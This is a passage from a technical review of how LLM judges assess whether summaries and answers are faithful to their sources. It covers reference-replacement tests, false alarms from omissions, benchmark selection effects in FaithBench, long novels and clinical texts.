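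Relying on memory can also make a judge reject a claim that the source supports. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced the reference answers with wrong ones and told judges to grade by the reference they were given. For each question, the judge graded one answer that matched the reference and one that didn't. The table shows the judges' accuracy on science questions when the replacement was a random answer of the same type.

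| Judge | Original reference | Replaced reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-30B with reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

A judge that rejected both answers every time would score 50%, and judges did often reject answers that matched the new reference. When the new reference was something the judge already believed, the drop in score almost disappeared, which suggests that the judge's own knowledge caused it. Detailed instructions and worked examples didn't solve the problem. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four question sets, so this version of the failure had become much smaller by 2025, at least in that model.

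The effect also seems smaller when the judge has a whole document. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) gave GPT-4o-mini Wikipedia articles altered to contain false facts. It scored a true but unsupported summary above a false but supported one in only 3.1% of cases. With unaltered articles, it preferred the unsupported summary in 0.2% of cases. The gap between the two scores was also narrower with altered articles, which could matter if a developer uses a fixed pass mark.

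Two frontier models from 2026 differ widely in how they treat true information that the reference doesn't contain. When Valjakka and colleagues asked them to judge faithfulness to short reference answers, GPT-5.4 flagged 76% of the 499 factually correct answers and Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 17%. When the researchers removed the extra material from a set of answers, the share of correct ones flagged fell from 53% to 23%, so many such flags are for true additions.

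Under the strict rule, GPT-5.4 was mostly right to flag additions, and Opus 4.7 was wrong to accept them. But the references were only a few words long, so Opus may reasonably have treated them as incomplete, and it could be stricter with a full article. When the prompt explained that missing information is not the same as a contradiction and allowed correct additions, GPT-5.4 flagged 15% of the correct answers and Opus flagged 11%. A clear rule removed most of the difference between them. The failure hasn't simply shrunk as models improved, and a developer who wants an addition like "Bristol" flagged should say so in the prompt and test whether the judge flags it.

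### Omissions mistaken for errors

Suppose a summary reads "The council approved the bridge repair on 4 March," and the source supports all of it. A judge might still report an inconsistency because the summary leaves out the contractor's withdrawal, which the source also mentions.

Peisakhovsky and colleagues read 100 false alarms from each judge. The two most common kinds were complaints about omissions and failures to see that a claim followed from the source. Less common kinds included overlooking a plain statement in the source, objecting to a harmless change of wording, and describing an error in text that didn't exist. The complaints about omissions surprised the researchers, because the prompt told the judges to look only for facts in the summary that the source didn't support. They attribute these complaints to the judges' limited ability to follow instructions.

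Judges may also flag omissions because they often matter. A reader who learns that the council approved the repair but not that the contractor has withdrawn will get the wrong idea of what happens next, and a judge trained to give helpful feedback might mention it. But omissions belong in a check for completeness. If they count as inconsistencies, short summaries will get more flags than long ones even when they are just as accurate.

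Telling a judge that errors exist seems to make false alarms more likely. In one FINAL experiment, judges saw only summaries known to contain errors. Adding a hint that there were inconsistencies raised GPT-4o's recall from 0.51 to 0.55 but lowered its precision from 0.77 to 0.70. Claude's scores didn't change. Developers should therefore be careful with prompts that imply there are errors, such as "Find the mistakes in this summary".

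A simple safeguard is to require the judge to quote the words it objects to in the summary before explaining the error. A program could then discard any complaint without a matching quotation. FINAL didn't test this, and a judge could still pass the check by quoting a nearby sentence and calling it incomplete. All four judges in FINAL are from 2024, so its results can't show whether 2026 models still make this mistake.

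### Small shifts of meaning

The closure error in the bridge summary is easy to miss because it changes so little of the text. FINAL distinguishes two kinds of missed error that also change little. In the first, the summary alters a detail from the source, such as saying the spacecraft "will return" its samples to Earth when the article reports that it already has. In the second, the summary takes every piece from the source but combines them wrongly, such as calling the research groundbreaking when the article uses that word for the mission. The false order of events in the bridge summary resembles this second kind.

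*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) lays out a systematic way to test for such shifts. A researcher edits a claim so that it goes further than its evidence, then checks whether the judge notices. These invented examples show five of the edits:

| Edit | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a hedge | The repair may take six weeks | The repair will take six weeks |
| Strengthen a quantifier | Some councillors objected | All councillors objected |
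| Drop a condition | Work will start if the council finds a contractor | Work will start |
| Add an intensifier | Costs rose | Costs rose substantially |
| Turn one event into a habit | Ahmed voted against the repair | Ahmed votes against repairs |

Each edit keeps almost every word, so a method that relies on shared words will miss it. Ramprasad and Wallace found signs that all the methods they tested do better when surface features such as word overlap are enough. They trained a small classifier on those features alone and used its results to sort summaries into easy, medium and hard. Every method, including GPT-4o-mini, did worst on the hard summaries. But the hard summaries are those where the classifier confidently disagreed with the human label. Summaries with wrong human labels would also tend to end up in this group, so labeling errors may explain some of the drop.

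One remedy is to ask the judge about these shifts directly. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) includes six questions about certainty in its checklist. One is whether the summary drops words such as "may" or "suggests" and so overstates a conclusion, and another is whether it keeps claims attached to the people or studies that made them. If the article had quoted Ahmed calling the repair a waste of money, a summary that called it that without attribution would fail the second question. Such questions may help only a little, since CheckEval's longer checklists did only slightly better than its short ones.

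A judge that is too strict about wording will flag differences that don't matter. *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (2026) used two LLMs to check claims against tables of figures. Llama 3.3 70B often marked claims false for any rounding, so the researchers changed the prompt to allow minor rounding. Most of the claims marked false by the other judge, a Qwen3 model, also differed from the data only by rounding. A judge needs to accept "about £2 million" when the source says £2.1 million, but reject "the bridge" when the source says "one lane". A prompt with an example of each would make that clearer than a general instruction to be strict.

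Newer models are probably better at finding small shifts in meaning, but the evidence is indirect. When judges had to quote the wrong words in RAGTruth answers, Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash. That test combined all kinds of error, so it doesn't show how much of the lead came from finding shifts in meaning.

### Inferences that people dispute

After reading that the contractor withdrew, a summariser might write "The council must now find a new contractor." This doesn't strictly follow from the article, because the council could abandon the repair or use its own workers, but many readers would accept it. Whether a judge should flag it depends on how much inference the rule allows, which most rules leave unspecified.

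Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, tried to make that boundary explicit in a benchmark called VeriGray. It has 2,044 sentences from 412 summaries, some by recent models such as GPT-5. Besides the usual categories for supported, contradicted and fabricated sentences, it has one called "Out-Dependent". If *D* is the source, *E* is knowledge about the world and *s* is the sentence, then *s* is Out-Dependent when

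D does not imply s, but D and E together do.

In one example, an article reports that the golfer Jack Nicklaus became the youngest person to wear a green jacket in 1963. In the summary, he became the youngest winner of the Masters Tournament. A golf fan knows that the Masters winner gets a green jacket and would call the sentence supported, while other readers would have to look it up. Annotators who chose this label had to cite a reliable web page for the missing fact.

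A separate label covers sentences with two readings. For example, one summary included the claim that a factory "was relocated from Xiamen due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The protests took place in 2007, but the source doesn't support that date for the move, so the sentence is right only if "in 2007" refers to the protests.

On average, about 9% of a summarising model's sentences were Out-Dependent. GPT-5 had clear hallucinations in about 6% of its sentences. If it also had an average share of Out-Dependent sentences, its measured error rate would be about 15% if the benchmark counted those as errors and about 6% if it didn't. That difference is larger than most gaps between models on a leaderboard.

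A weakness of this definition is that world knowledge alone implies every true fact, so "Bristol", if true, is Out-Dependent, just like the sentence about the Masters. Yet an editor might well accept the sentence about the Masters, because it interprets something in the article, and remove "Bristol", because it adds something new. The definition also seems harsh on the claim about a new contractor. Most readers would make that inference themselves, but it doesn't strictly follow even with world knowledge, so it counts as fabricated.

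Many sentences in summaries closely paraphrase the source. Ding and colleagues suggest that automatic judges could clear these with confidence, leaving people to check only the rest. This is more realistic than expecting a judge to settle cases on which experts disagree. That disagreement is also the main reason not to expect newer models to eliminate the problem. A stronger model may miss fewer deductions that plainly follow from the source, but someone would still have to specify how much background knowledge a particular newspaper or hospital wants to allow.

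### FaithBench and its hard cases

LLM judges often score lowest on FaithBench, which Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) built from summaries by ten LLMs. None of the 12 detectors they tested had a balanced accuracy above 58%. GPT-4-Turbo scored 57.7%, GPT-4o 56.3% and GPT-3.5-Turbo 44.9%, where chance is 50%.

The benchmark is hard by design. Bao and colleagues wanted annotators to work on cases that automatic methods couldn't settle, so they ran five detectors, including GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo, on summaries from a public leaderboard. They kept articles for which the detectors disagreed on at least seven of the ten summaries. After removing unsuitable articles, they had 660 summaries of 66 passages. Some of the passages were written to trick a summariser, for example by combining facts about two unrelated people in the same profession.

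Selecting summaries on which judges disagree pushes the judges' scores towards chance, even if the judges are good. Suppose two judges are each right on 90% of summaries and make their errors independently. They disagree on 18% of the summaries (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). In each of these cases one is right and the other is wrong, so each judge is right only 50% of the time. The same would be true of two judges that were each right on 99% of all summaries.

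FaithBench used five detectors and kept some summaries on which they agreed, so the selection effect is less exact there. It still helps explain how GPT-3.5-Turbo could score below chance, which is hard to attribute to difficulty alone. But GPT-4-Turbo and the MiniCheck models weren't used to choose the articles and also scored below 58, so many of the cases must be difficult for other judges too. Human annotators also struggled with them, and their first-round agreement was sometimes no better than chance. It rose a good deal only after they had discussed their differences.

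The scoring rule also affects a judge's measured accuracy. FaithBench has two labels for borderline claims. "Benign" means that a claim is unsupported but acceptable to a reader, usually because it is true or a sensible inference. "Questionable" means that people may disagree about whether it is an error. The original scores count benign cases as consistent and questionable ones as errors, so a judge that followed the strict rule and flagged "Bristol" would lose marks.

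*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) left out both grey categories and rescored the judges on a version with 75 articles. GPT-4o's balanced accuracy was 62.5 with the same type of prompt as before and 65.9 with the prompt from FACTS Grounding. A newer model, OpenAI's o3-mini, reached 68.8 at high reasoning effort. Changing the scoring and prompt for GPT-4o therefore made more difference than replacing it with o3-mini.

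The same judges' scores on three less selective benchmarks show how unusual FaithBench is. With the FACTS prompt, GPT-4o averaged 80 on those benchmarks and o3-mini 77. FaithBench is useful for comparing judges on hard cases, but, as Bao and colleagues warn, its scores shouldn't be read as the accuracy to expect on ordinary summaries. The newest judges that Tamber and colleagues tested on it, including Llama 4 Maverick, date from early 2025, so their results don't show how well a 2026 model would do.

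### Showing the judge annotated errors

Tamber and colleagues also tried to improve the judges. Their method, FaithJudge, shows the judge other summaries of the same article in which people have marked the errors. Each marked passage comes with a label and, where possible, the relevant part of the source. FaithBench has ten summaries of each article, so the judge sees nine annotated summaries and evaluates the tenth.

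The table compares balanced accuracy on FaithBench with and without these examples. The scores without them use the FACTS prompt.

| Judge | Without annotated summaries | With annotated summaries |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, high effort | 68.8 | 84.0 |
| GPT-4o | 65.9 | 79.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.6 | 77.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 52.6 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.9 | 60.8 |

Four of the five judges improved by more than ten points, and only the small Llama model didn't benefit. With the examples, o3-mini caught 322 of the 396 summaries with clear errors and passed 176 of the 203 consistent ones. With more examples, it found more errors but also raised slightly more false alarms. A majority vote of o3-mini and three other judges scored 80.2, lower than o3-mini alone.

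Some of the gain probably comes from giving the judge part of the answer. If another summary of the bridge article also said the whole bridge was closed, and an annotator had marked that error and pointed to the sentence about the lane, the judge would only have to recognise the same mistake. LLMs often make mistakes about the same passage in an article, particularly if someone wrote it to trick them. The examples also show the judge what these annotators counted as an error, which helps it match their labels even if other annotators would disagree.

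Annotated examples can help even when they don't contain the answer. On FINAL, adding a few worked examples to the prompt raised the judges' average F1 from 0.46 to 0.54, though asking them to reason first helped more, raising it to 0.60. Testing FaithJudge with annotated summaries of *other* articles would show how much of its gain comes from learning the rule rather than from seeing the same errors.

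FaithJudge's main limitation is that someone has to annotate several summaries of each article first. That suits a leaderboard, where new models summarise the same articles repeatedly, but not a newspaper checking a summary of today's council meeting. The method seems worth the effort on the leaderboard. Tamber and colleagues ranked the ten summarising models by the errors people had found in their summaries. Of the 45 possible pairs of models, FaithJudge reversed the order of six, while the company's older leaderboard, which uses a small detector, reversed 16. The older leaderboard covers a wider set of articles, so some of its reversals may reflect real differences in the models' performance on those articles.

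The examples didn't help o3-mini much with borderline summaries. It flagged 34 of the 84 benign summaries and 38 of the 67 questionable ones. When it could label a summary benign, it did so for only 10 of the 84 benign ones. Tamber and colleagues therefore use FaithJudge only for yes/no verdicts.

### Harmless edits and filler

A judge should keep its verdict on a summary when someone rewords it without changing its claims, and change the verdict when someone corrects an error. Ramprasad and Wallace tested six automatic methods for both behaviors, using summaries that people had found inconsistent and then fixed with as few edits as possible. For the harmless changes, GPT-4 paraphrased, simplified or reworded the faulty summaries.

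GPT-4o-mini, the only LLM judge in the test, performed best. It consistently gave corrected summaries higher scores and changed its scores little after harmless edits. Among the smaller models, AlignScore, UniEval and an entailment method called SummaC sometimes reacted more to rewording than to a real correction. MiniCheck and UniEval often lowered their scores when a sentence was reworded with a negative, such as when "mistakenly believed" the test was on a certain day became "did not realize" it wasn't.

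Filler misled the small models even more. The researchers looked for phrases that were common in high-scoring summaries and added one of them, "the document discusses", which makes no claim, to other summaries. In one hand-picked example, adding the phrase raised MiniCheck's score for the claim that water has "structural memory" from 0.005 to 0.49. On average, adding phrases like this raised the scores of SummaC and the three specialised models by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting the errors did, but hardly changed GPT-4o-mini's scores.

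Adding a true sentence copied from the source to a faulty summary similarly raised the scores of most of the methods, though not GPT-4o-mini's. Some increase is correct for a score based on the share of supported claims. The bridge summary would go from 4/7 to 5/8 if it also mentioned that one lane will close, even though all its errors would remain. Under the strict rule, a faulty summary still fails no matter how many true sentences are added.

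GPT-4 may have introduced errors in some of the edits meant to be harmless, though Ramprasad and Wallace think this was rare. The filler test doesn't have that problem, and its results are the clearest sign that small checkers rely partly on surface patterns. The checkers' scores on LLM-AggreFact don't show this drawback, which matters most when a company might tune its summariser to score well on the checker.

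GPT-4o-mini was a small, cheap LLM even in 2024, so this failure was already minor in LLM judges, and 2026 models had less room to improve. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* includes harmless edits as controls alongside edits that change meaning. One control adds a clause that only restates something the sentence already names, and another adds or removes bold text, lists or headings. Extra hedges were also planned as a harmless edit but were removed because a hedge changes how firmly the writer commits to a claim.

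## Long sources and specialist text

The bridge article has only four sentences, so a judge can reread all of it for every claim. In a 300-page inquiry report on the same repair, chapter 2 might give the cost as £2.1 million and chapter 9 might correct it to £3.4 million. A judge that stopped at chapter 2 would pass the wrong figure. A summary might also say that councillors lost confidence in the contractor over the year. No single sentence would confirm that, so the judge would have to check it against accounts of dozens of meetings.

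A longer source also makes it harder to show that a claim is unsupported. A single mention of the city anywhere in the 300 pages would be enough to support "Bristol", so the judge has to read all of them before calling it unsupported.

### Selecting passages

A common shortcut is to search the source for passages that resemble the claim and show the judge only those. This works well for facts stated in one place. In Kumar and colleagues' test, using three sentences per claim worked almost as well as using the full source, but the sources averaged fewer than 30 sentences.

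Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, used a typical version of the method. For each summary sentence *s*, a program finds the most similar source sentences and adds *w* neighbouring sentences on each side to make snippets *d*₁ to *d*ₖ. A checker *M* compares the summary sentence with each snippet, and the highest score counts:

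score(s) = max M(s, dᵢ), over i = 1 to k.

Taking the maximum makes sense if one passage is enough to show whether the source supports the claim. But with the inquiry report, the snippet from chapter 2 would give "£2.1 million" a high score, and nothing in chapter 9 could lower it.

The search can also miss the passage that matters. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Verifiable by Construction*, using 222 questions that an LLM had written from known sections of four clinical guidelines. The top ten results of a keyword search included the right section 81% of the time. A search by similarity of meaning reached 89%, and an LLM that chose about four sections from short descriptions reached 92%. A judge that never sees the right section will tend to flag a correct claim. Other sections may sometimes contain the same evidence, so these rates slightly understate how often a search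 finds enough evidence for a claim that needs one passage. But a claim about the whole document may need many passages, and a search is much less likely to find them all. If it finds each of ten passages 90% of the time, independently, it finds all ten only 35% of the time.

Mujahid and colleagues looked for this effect in six small checkers, including MiniCheck and AlignScore. They measured how broad a claim was by its average similarity to every sentence in the source. Most checkers gave broader claims lower scores on legal judgments and science fiction stories, but many gave them higher scores on sets of computer science papers, perhaps because several papers repeated the same point.

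The study had no human labels, so the broader claims may actually have contained more errors. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) offers some support for this. In summaries of narrative books, sentences about top-level points had a faithfulness score of 0.50, compared with 0.60 for sentences about details. For analytical books, the scores were closer, at 0.575 and 0.590. Since that framework is automated, it could have the same difficulty judging broad claims.

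Scores also depend on how much text surrounds each passage. On the legal judgments, AlignScore's average rose from 0.36 with no neighbouring sentences to 0.64 with two on each side. Mujahid and colleagues treat this as an improvement, which is plausible for legal arguments that run over several sentences. Without labels, though, the result shows only that a developer using a pass mark of 0.5 could turn many failures into passes by adding neighbouring sentences.

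### Reports, papers and stories

Zhong and Litman (2025), in *A Tale of Evaluating Factual Consistency*, ran 11 evaluators on four datasets of long documents with human labels. Three were small checkers (AlignScore, MiniCheck and INFUSE). Four used larger language models: GPT-4o, Gemini, the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck, and FineSurE, which has an LLM reason about each sentence and name the type of error. The other four adjusted MiniCheck's scores according to the structure of the text.

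Each summary has two labels. The binary label marks a summary as inconsistent if people found an error in any sentence, and the fine-grained label is the share of its sentences or clauses that are consistent. The table shows GPT-4o's results.

| Dataset | Sources | Average words per source | Summaries | Balanced accuracy (binary) | AUC-ROC (binary) | Pearson correlation (fine-grained) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
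| DiverSumm | Government reports, scientific papers | 2,000–4,400 | 293 | 53.2 | 82.5 | 0.59 |
| LongEval | Stories, medical papers | 3,900–7,500 | 80 | 71.3 | 84.4 | 0.88 |
| Ramprasad'24 | Bills, medical papers | 1,700–1,800 | 200 | 54.0 | 60.2 | 0.44 |
| UniSumEval | Reports, papers, stories, interviews, meetings | 1,000–6,300 | 980 | 52.7 | 69.7 | 0.51 |

GPT-4o has very poor balanced accuracy on three of the four datasets, largely because of the threshold for passing a summary. A summary passed if GPT-4o accepted more than half of its sentences, so GPT-4o could flag seven sentences out of 15 and still pass it. The human label was a fail if the summary contained even one error. GPT-4o does much better on AUC-ROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold.

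Fine-grained labels don't need a pass mark, and they distinguish a summary with one error from a summary with ten. This distinction matters most when nearly every summary has an error. The published scores for LongEval imply that only five of its 80 summaries were free of errors, so any binary result on it depends heavily on those five. Binary AUC-ROC and the fine-grained correlation ranked the 11 evaluators almost identically on UniSumEval (a rank correlation of 0.99), but their rankings were unrelated on LongEval (−0.09).

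The evaluators' most obvious failure was false alarms. In UniSumEval, people found errors in 392 of 5,299 sentences. FineSurE flagged 1,129 sentences, about three quarters of which were correct. The published results imply that FineSurE caught about 73% of the faulty sentences and wrongly flagged about 17% of the correct ones. Those rates are close to Gemini 2.5 Flash's on single claims from LLM-AggreFact, so the rarity of errors is enough to explain the high share of false alarms, without any effect of document length.

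The evaluators also did worse on summaries by better models. GPT-4o's correlation with the human labels was 0.54 for summaries by models that predate LLMs, 0.43 for those by open LLMs and 0.02 for those by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2.1. Gemini's fell from 0.59 to 0.14. Zhong and Litman attribute the drop to subtler errors. Another likely cause is that stronger models write more summaries without errors, which leaves fewer differences in the human labels for an evaluator to match, as with SummEval.

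Some of the missed errors show why a long source is harder. One story opens with Starrett Blade trapped by a feared space pirate, and a summary called Blade a space pirate too. Later parts of the story show that Blade hunts pirates. Only two of the 11 evaluators, one of them GPT-4o, caught the mistake. In another case, GPT-4 wrote that a story "explores themes of isolation, adaptation" and the ethics of colonisation. Annotators marked this as an addition because the story never states its themes, but all the LLM-based evaluators accepted it. Readers could reasonably dispute the annotators' label, as they do with other inferences.

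Capable judges working sentence by sentence seem to handle sources of a few thousand words without serious difficulty. In *Averaging Bias*, an annotator who couldn't see the judges' verdicts labelled 492 sentences from four benchmarks, including DiverSumm. Qwen3-32B's verdicts differed from the annotator's labels on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the benchmark. Verdicts from the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B differed on up to 29%.

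### Novels of up to 100,000 tokens

*LongNovel* (2026) tests much longer sources. Its 600 test summaries, half of them faulty, cover passages of four lengths from Chinese novels and English books. The table gives balanced accuracy as a percentage.

| Judge | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 | 64,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 78.5 | 81.0 | 83.0 | 83.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 78.5 | 77.0 | 81.0 | 74.0 |
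| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.5 | 66.5 | 68.0 | 67.0 |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 75.5 | 73.5 | 68.0 | 67.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 59.0 | 57.5 | 59.7 | 58.0 |

The four commercial judges are within three points of each other at 16,000 tokens but 16 points apart at 100,000. The choice of LLM made little difference with short sources in Hsiao's test, but it can make a large one with a whole novel. Each of the two longest lengths has only 100 summaries, so GPT-5.2's decline could be chance. The gap between the two DeepSeek models at 100,000 tokens is less likely to be chance, because their 95% intervals (60 to 74 and 75 to 90) don't overlap. Verdicts no longer necessarily get worse with long sources, and the test didn't include the strongest models of 2026.

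Balanced accuracy hides a difference between Claude and DeepSeek-v3, which both scored 67.0 at the longest length. The paper also reports the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), and when half the summaries are faulty,

MCC = (recall + specificity − 1) / √(1 − (recall − specificity)²).

Claude's MCC of 0.34 means that it was right on about two thirds of the faulty summaries and two thirds of the sound ones. DeepSeek-v3's MCC of 0.433 means that it was right on 98% of one group and 36% of the other. We can't tell from the formula which group was which, because it is symmetric, but a judge with such uneven accuracy might improve with a different pass mark.

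Small models sometimes gave no verdict. Llama 3.1 8B scored zero at the two longest lengths because it repeated itself or wrote its own summary of the novel, and *LongNovel* counts a missing verdict as wrong. Other judges flagged a sentence and then offered the same sentence as the correction, or failed to recognize that a general statement described a series of actions in the story.

Passage selection gave mixed results here. The researchers cut each summary into pieces of about 75 characters, matched each piece with a passage from the novel, and passed the summary only if every piece passed. GPT-5.2 gained one or two points, but DeepSeek-v3 fell to 51.0 at 64,000 tokens and to 50.0, which is chance, at 100,000. Requiring every piece to pass probably explains much of the drop. A 1,200-word English summary has about 90 pieces, and if a judge wrongly flags just 1% of sound pieces, only about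 40% of sound summaries pass.

Fine-tuning appeared to help far more. Training on sources of up to 32,000 tokens raised Qwen3-8B's score from 48.0 to 76.0 at the longest length. But LLMs produced much of the training data by inserting errors into sound summaries on request, and the test set contains errors made the same way. Training only on naturally occurring errors raised the model's score at 16,000 tokens by less than one point, compared with 20 points for the full training set. The model may have learned partly to recognise how LLMs insert errors.

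The labels also warrant some caution, partly because LLMs supplied the initial ones for the natural errors. A summary counts as sound if it scores at least 3 out of 5 for consistency, which is looser than the strict rule. Two annotators validated 204 of the test summaries and agreed closely, but they saw a faulty summary and a sound one side by side, which made their task easier than the judges'. The main results combine Chinese and English, so they don't show whether judges do worse in one language than the other.

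### Small checkers on medical text

Judging specialist text also requires knowing which differences in wording matter. A clinical guideline that says doctors "should" offer a drug to patients with diabetes doesn't support a claim that they "must" offer it, or that all patients should get it.

Small entailment models have done poorly at finding unsupported claims in medicine. In *Faithful by Design*, the July 2026 study of clinical trial summaries, unsupported claims were the most serious problem, with an average rating of 1.55 out of 3, where 3 is best. The entailment scores had almost no correlation with those ratings (−0.058). With only 51 rated pairs, the 95% interval runs from about −0.33 to 0.22, so a weak relation is still possible. One annotator gave all the ratings, and the study doesn't describe that person as a clinical expert.

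The study attributes the normal scores of plausible additions to the fact that they don't contradict the trial record. But an entailment model is supposed to give such additions a low probability of support. A simpler possibility is that this model, a small version of DeBERTa, gave low support to almost everything. Its average scores for the three summarising models were between 0.16 and 0.25. The result is a reason to be cautious about using small entailment models on specialist text, but it doesn't show how LLM judges perform.

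An LLM judge can err in the opposite direction. *FActBench* (Afzal, Vladika and Matthes, 2025) used GPT-4o mini and an entailment model to check medical texts claim by claim. Eight people with medical backgrounds scored 80 of the texts for factual correctness from 1 to 100, with two people scoring each text.

| Text | GPT-4o mini | Entailment model | Both must agree | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
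| Summaries of medical papers | 96.9 | 85.4 | 83.5 | 84.0 |
| Summaries for lay readers | 97.6 | 91.1 | 88.9 | 88.7 |
| Answers from supplied passages | 100.0 | 83.0 | 83.0 | 87.3 |
| Answers with no source | 88.2 | 31.6 | 31.3 | 62.7 |

GPT-4o mini was too generous every time. Accepting a claim only if both checkers supported it brought the average scores for both kinds of summary within a point of the human averages. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because requiring agreement can only lower a score, and for answers with no source it lowered the score to half the human figure. The checkers and the people may also have rejected different claims despite the similar averages. Afzal and colleagues also counted Wikipedia as evidence, so a true claim could pass even if the source didn't support it.

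### Quotes as a short source

A judge can skip most of a long document if the model that wrote the text quotes its evidence. Zhang and colleagues had 14 LLMs answer their 222 clinical questions and attach a word-for-word quote to every claim. A program checked that each quote appeared in the guideline. DeepSeek-v4-flash then read only the question, the claim and the quotes, and judged whether the quotes fully supported, partly supported, did not support or contradicted the claim.

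On 70 cases, the judge agreed with two human annotators about as well as they agreed with each other. Cohen's kappa was 0.86 between the judge and one annotator, 0.81 between the judge and the other, and 0.85 between the two annotators. The annotators labelled the cases separately and without seeing the judge's verdicts, but both co-wrote the paper and the sample is small. Other judges gave somewhat different verdicts on the full set, with a kappa of 0.79 between DeepSeek and GPT-5 mini and 0.65 between DeepSeek and Grok 4.3.

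The next table shows four of the models that answered the questions. The last column also includes claims whose missing evidence DeepSeek found elsewhere in the sections the model had read.

| Model | Claims with a genuine quote | Fully supported by the quotes | Supported by the quotes or the sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
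| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

In one case, Opus advised counselling a patient about low-dose aspirin "started from 12 weeks' gestation", but its quote gave only the dose and the purpose, not when to start. Opus also put more into each sentence than GPT-5.4 did. Its quotes fully supported 59% of its cited claims under 25 words, but only 28% of claims with 35 words or more. Length doesn't explain the whole gap between the models, because GPT-5.4 did better at every length.

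Checked against the quotes, 63% of Opus's claims fail, but at most 15% fail when checked against the sections. Most of the failures are therefore badly chosen quotes rather than invented medical facts, though they still matter to a doctor who wants to verify an answer quickly. The judge's high agreement with people applies only to comparing a claim with a short quote. It doesn't show that the judge could check the same claim against a whole guideline, where another section might add a condition that the quote leaves out.

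### LLM judges on clinical summaries

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies published up to February 2026. Ten of the studies reported Cohen's kappa between LLM judges and experts, with a median of 0.78, but these covered tasks as different as assessing medical image quality and judging personalised longevity recommendations. Far fewer results concern whether a clinical summary matches the patient's records.

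The largest of them split accounts of hospital stays into 13,290 statements and checked each against the records. The judge agreed with experts on 89%. How good that is depends on how many statements were wrong. *Faithful by Design* cites a study by Asgari and colleagues in which clinicians found hallucinations in 1.47% of 12,999 sentences from clinical summaries, so a judge that never flagged anything would have agreed with those clinicians 98.5% of the time.

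Kappa allows for this and is usually lower than raw agreement. In a study of discharge summaries and educator dialogues, 80% agreement corresponded to a kappa of 0.59. MedVAL, which trains judges to grade the risk of errors in medical text on four levels, reached a kappa of 0.67. Grading risk is harder than giving a yes/no verdict because a judge can notice an error and still misjudge how dangerous it is.

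Studies of clinical summaries also conflict. According to Li and colleagues, Croxford and colleagues found that LLM judges agreed strongly with people on summaries of several clinical documents, using a detailed scoring guide for documentation quality. Vasilev and colleagues found that judges detected hallucinations in clinical summaries poorly. On some qualities, the judges' scores matched the experts' less closely than did those of BERTScore, an older measure of text similarity. The guide Croxford and colleagues used covers more than factual consistency, so judges could agree well with people on it and still be poor at detecting unsupported claims.

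The choice of human reference can affect measured agreement as much as the choice of judge. In one reviewed study, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. When experts disagree, a judge can easily match one of them, so the higher figure is a poor measure of whether a hospital could rely on the judge's verdicts.
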